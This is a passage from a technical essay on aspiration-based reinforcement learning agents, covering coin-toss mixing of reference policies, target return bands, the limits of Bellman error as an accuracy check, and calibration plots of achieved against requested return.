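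Jiang and Huang search over a set of value functions and a set of weight functions to obtain lower and upper limits on a policy's true value. The limits are valid if either set contains the right function, and the distance between them reflects how badly the other set fits. If the data lack actions that the policy takes, the right weights do not exist, and the quality of the limits depends entirely on the set of value functions.

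### Tossing a coin once

An agent can avoid endpoints in later states altogether if it tosses a biased coin once at the start, like the crude policy in the feasibility proof, and then follows one of two reference policies for the whole episode. If L̂ and Û are their measured average returns, the agent follows the high policy with probability

p = ( τ − L̂ ) / ( Û − L̂ )

Its expected return is (1 − p)L + pU, where L and U are the true values. The target equals (1 − p)L̂ + pÛ, so

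miss = (1 − p) · ( L − L̂ ) + p · ( U − Û )

The miss is a weighted average of the two endpoint errors, so it can't exceed the larger one. Suppose the measured returns are 0.3 and 0.8 and the target is 0.5, so the higher endpoint gets weight p = 0.4. If the true values are 0.33 and 0.78, the miss is 0.6 × 0.03 − 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.01.

The formula does not depend on episode length. In the worst case, a rescaling agent with γ = 0.99 misses the target by 199 times its largest endpoint error, while an agent that tosses one coin misses by at most that error. With returns between 0 and 1 and 877 test episodes per policy, the one-coin agent misses by at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. This holds even if every value network is wrong, as long as the policies stay frozen and the environment is the same as in the test.

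Heitzig, Dima and Fischer reject this agent as catastrophic for safety when the two policies are the minimizer and the maximizer, as in their climate example.

Using moderate reference policies answers much of this objection. The agent's probability of causing any particular accident is the weighted average of the two policies' probabilities, so it is at most the larger of the two. If a policy causes no accidents in 738 test episodes, its accident rate is below about 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. These rates do not apply to a rescaling agent, because it combines the two policies' actions into sequences that nobody has tested.

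A moderate average return does not imply moderate behavior. A climate policy could reach the right average temperature by risking extremes, so a designer has to check what happens in the episodes as well as their returns.

The coin toss also spreads the returns out. Even if each policy always gave exactly its average, the standard deviation would be

( U − L ) · √( p(1 − p) )

which is about 0.24 in the example with returns of 0.3 and 0.8. A robot that shops every week averages this out, but an agent with a single task can't. The spread shrinks if the designer checks more policies and the agent mixes the two nearest ones. With policies that return 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a target of 0.42 requires a mixture of 0.3 and 0.5, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.1.

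Dumas's agents with a fixed relative position λ could supply such a set of policies, since a designer can measure their returns, as Dumas notes in *Aspiration-based Q-learning*.

Replacing the single coin toss with randomization at every step would not help. Dima and colleagues point out that for any policy with memory, there is a memoryless policy that takes each action in each state just as often on average. The memoryless policy that matches the coin toss would give the same expected return, but it would also visit the dangerous states just as often.

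The agent that tosses a coin cannot choose among suitable actions at each step. Dima and colleagues use that choice to favor actions that, for example, stay close to a default policy or keep the agent out of states from which it could cause great disorder.

### Target intervals

If the user accepts any average return within a band, the agent can aim at the center and still land in the band if it misses by up to half the band's width. A household that is content with 18 to 24 apples a week can ask for 21 and tolerate a miss of 3 in either direction.

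The guarantee requires much less testing when the band is wider. For an agent that tosses a coin between two policies with returns between 0 and 1, widening the band from 0.05 to 0.1 on each side reduces the test episodes needed per policy from 877 to 220. For a rescaling agent with γ = 0.99, a band of 5 on each side covers the worst case only if every endpoint is accurate to about 0.025.

An agent can sometimes meet a narrower target band by aiming off center. If tests show misses between −0.04 and +0.02, an agent that aims 0.01 above the center needs a band 0.06 wide, while one that aims at the center needs 0.08.

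Dima and colleagues instead use the band as an interval of acceptable returns that their agent carries from step to step. The agent picks one action freely, shifts the interval into that action's range and shrinks it if necessary. If the result is too high or too low, the agent mixes in an action that counteracts it. A narrower interval leaves more room to choose the action mixture now, while a wider one keeps more options open later. They suggest shrinking the interval steadily to a single point. With one metric and ten steps left, for example, it would lose 10 percent of its original width at each step.

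An agent that uses the full width of the band in this way has no margin for error, because its expected return may already lie at the edge. The designer can reserve a margin by giving the agent a narrower band than the user's. If the user accepts 18 to 24 apples and the agent missed by at most 1 in tests, the agent should get a band of 19 to 23.

### What the residuals reveal during training

The easiest number to log during training is the temporal-difference error, the gap between a network's estimate and its training target for a single transition. Its average over possible outcomes is the Bellman error, which is the residual with the opposite sign. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the size of the Bellman error is a poor guide to the accuracy of the values. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they compared fitted Q-evaluation with a method that minimizes the Bellman error directly.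 The value errors below are shares of the average true value.

| Source of the data | Direct method: squared Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.96 | 3% | 39 | 3% |
| Slightly noisy version | 2.02 | 36% | 1,376 | 13% |
| Very noisy version | 0.09 | 50% | 144 | 25% |

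On the noisiest data, the direct method had a Bellman error about 1,600 times smaller but a value error twice as large. Its Bellman error was lowest when its values were least accurate.

The Bellman error is more informative when the value functions being compared come from the same algorithm and the data come from the policy itself. Under those conditions, Fujimoto and colleagues found that its average size correlated strongly with the value error. This may help explain an apparently conflicting result in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). They found that a high temporal-difference error on held-out transitions was the main cause of poor performance when agents learned from little data, and that choosing training settings to reduce this error was effective across two sets of simulated control tasks. But they judged agents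 by their scores, and a maximizer can score well with inaccurate values.

According to *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025), error on held-out data can also rise without any memorization of the training data, because each update of the frozen copy changes the training targets for transitions that the network has not seen. Larger networks generally had lower errors on both training and held-out data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the Bellman residual as a poor proxy for accuracy, partly because these targets keep changing.

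Most deep learning code computes the temporal difference error as the difference between a training target and a prediction, but it was originally defined as the difference between successive predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) shows that the gap between the two can grow as networks become more nonlinear. For an aspiration-based agent, the relevant errors are those of the frozen networks it acts with, so a designer should recompute them from these networks instead of copying them from the training log.

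Squaring the temporal-difference error causes a further problem when outcomes are random. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 0 or a state that gives a reward of 10, after which the episode ends. The true values are 5 for the action and 0 and 10 for the two states. With these values, the error is 5 in size at the first step and 0 at the second, so the squares add up to 25. A network that gets the action's value right but estimates the two states at 2.5 and 7.5 has errors of 2.5 in size at both steps, and the squares add up to only 12.5. Choosing between the two by squared error would therefore favor the wrong values.

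van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, identify the cause as a variance term that squaring adds and that differs between candidates. Their method keeps the sign of each error. For every pair of candidate value functions, it multiplies the errors of one candidate by the difference between the two candidates and averages the products over held-out transitions. It subtracts a penalty that depends on the size of the difference and selects the candidate whose worst score is lowest.

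In the example, the errors of the wrong values are +2.5 and −2.5 in the two final states, and the differences between the candidates there are also +2.5 and −2.5. Multiplying the error by the difference gives 6.25 in both states, so the products do not cancel. For the true values, the products average to zero.

The method builds on an earlier one by Liu and colleagues, which multiplies the errors by the candidate value functions themselves. On the Hopper robot, the newer method was often more accurate, and on a standard set of evaluation tasks the two performed about equally. Both compare estimates of a fixed policy's value, so they suit reference policies better than a learned maximum that changes during training. They also need at least one good candidate and data that cover the states that matter.

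When the designer can run the policy, the signed residuals along its path add up to the error in its estimated value. This is the identity behind the miss formula, and Jiang and Huang also prove it. In a single episode, the intermediate estimates cancel, so the sum is the return minus the starting estimate. The sum therefore gives the designer no more information about the total error than the average return does, but grouping the residuals by step or by type of state shows where the error arises. The miss formula allows the same breakdown for the aspiration-based agent, with separate terms for the upper residual, the lower residual and clipping.

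### Plotting achieved against requested return

The miss is measurable directly. A designer can freeze the agent, give it a series of targets across its accepted range, run many episodes for each, and plot the average return against the target. A perfect agent's points lie on the diagonal. This keeps the sign of each miss, which Dumas's combined error measure discards, and the shape of the curve hints at the cause:

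| Shape of the curve | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the diagonal but below it | Both endpoints are too high by the same amount |
| Flatter than the diagonal, crossing it near the middle | The estimated range is too wide |
| Steeper than the diagonal, crossing it near the middle | The estimated range is too narrow |
| Flat at the top | The agent is already maximizing and can't return more |
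| A sudden jump | Two actions have similar estimates but very different true values |

If returns lie between 0 and 1, running 1,218 episodes at each of eleven targets (13,398 in all) is enough to estimate the expected return at every target to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. An agent that tosses one coin to choose between two policies needs far fewer episodes, because its expected return is a straight line in the target, determined by the values of those two policies. A rescaling agent's expected return can jump between two tested targets.

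Where possible, each plot should cover a single start state, because errors from different start states can cancel out. If the agent overshoots its target by 0.2 from half of its start states and falls short by 0.2 from the other half, the average lies exactly on the diagonal.

A designer can also use a steadily rising curve to correct the agent. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0, 5 and 10 and estimates of −1, 5 and 11, a target of 9 produced an average of 8.33. The curve shows that a target of 9.8 produces an average of 9, so the designer can give the agent 9.8 when the user wants 9. The correction is valid only for the frozen agent and the start states in the test, and further training makes it out of date.
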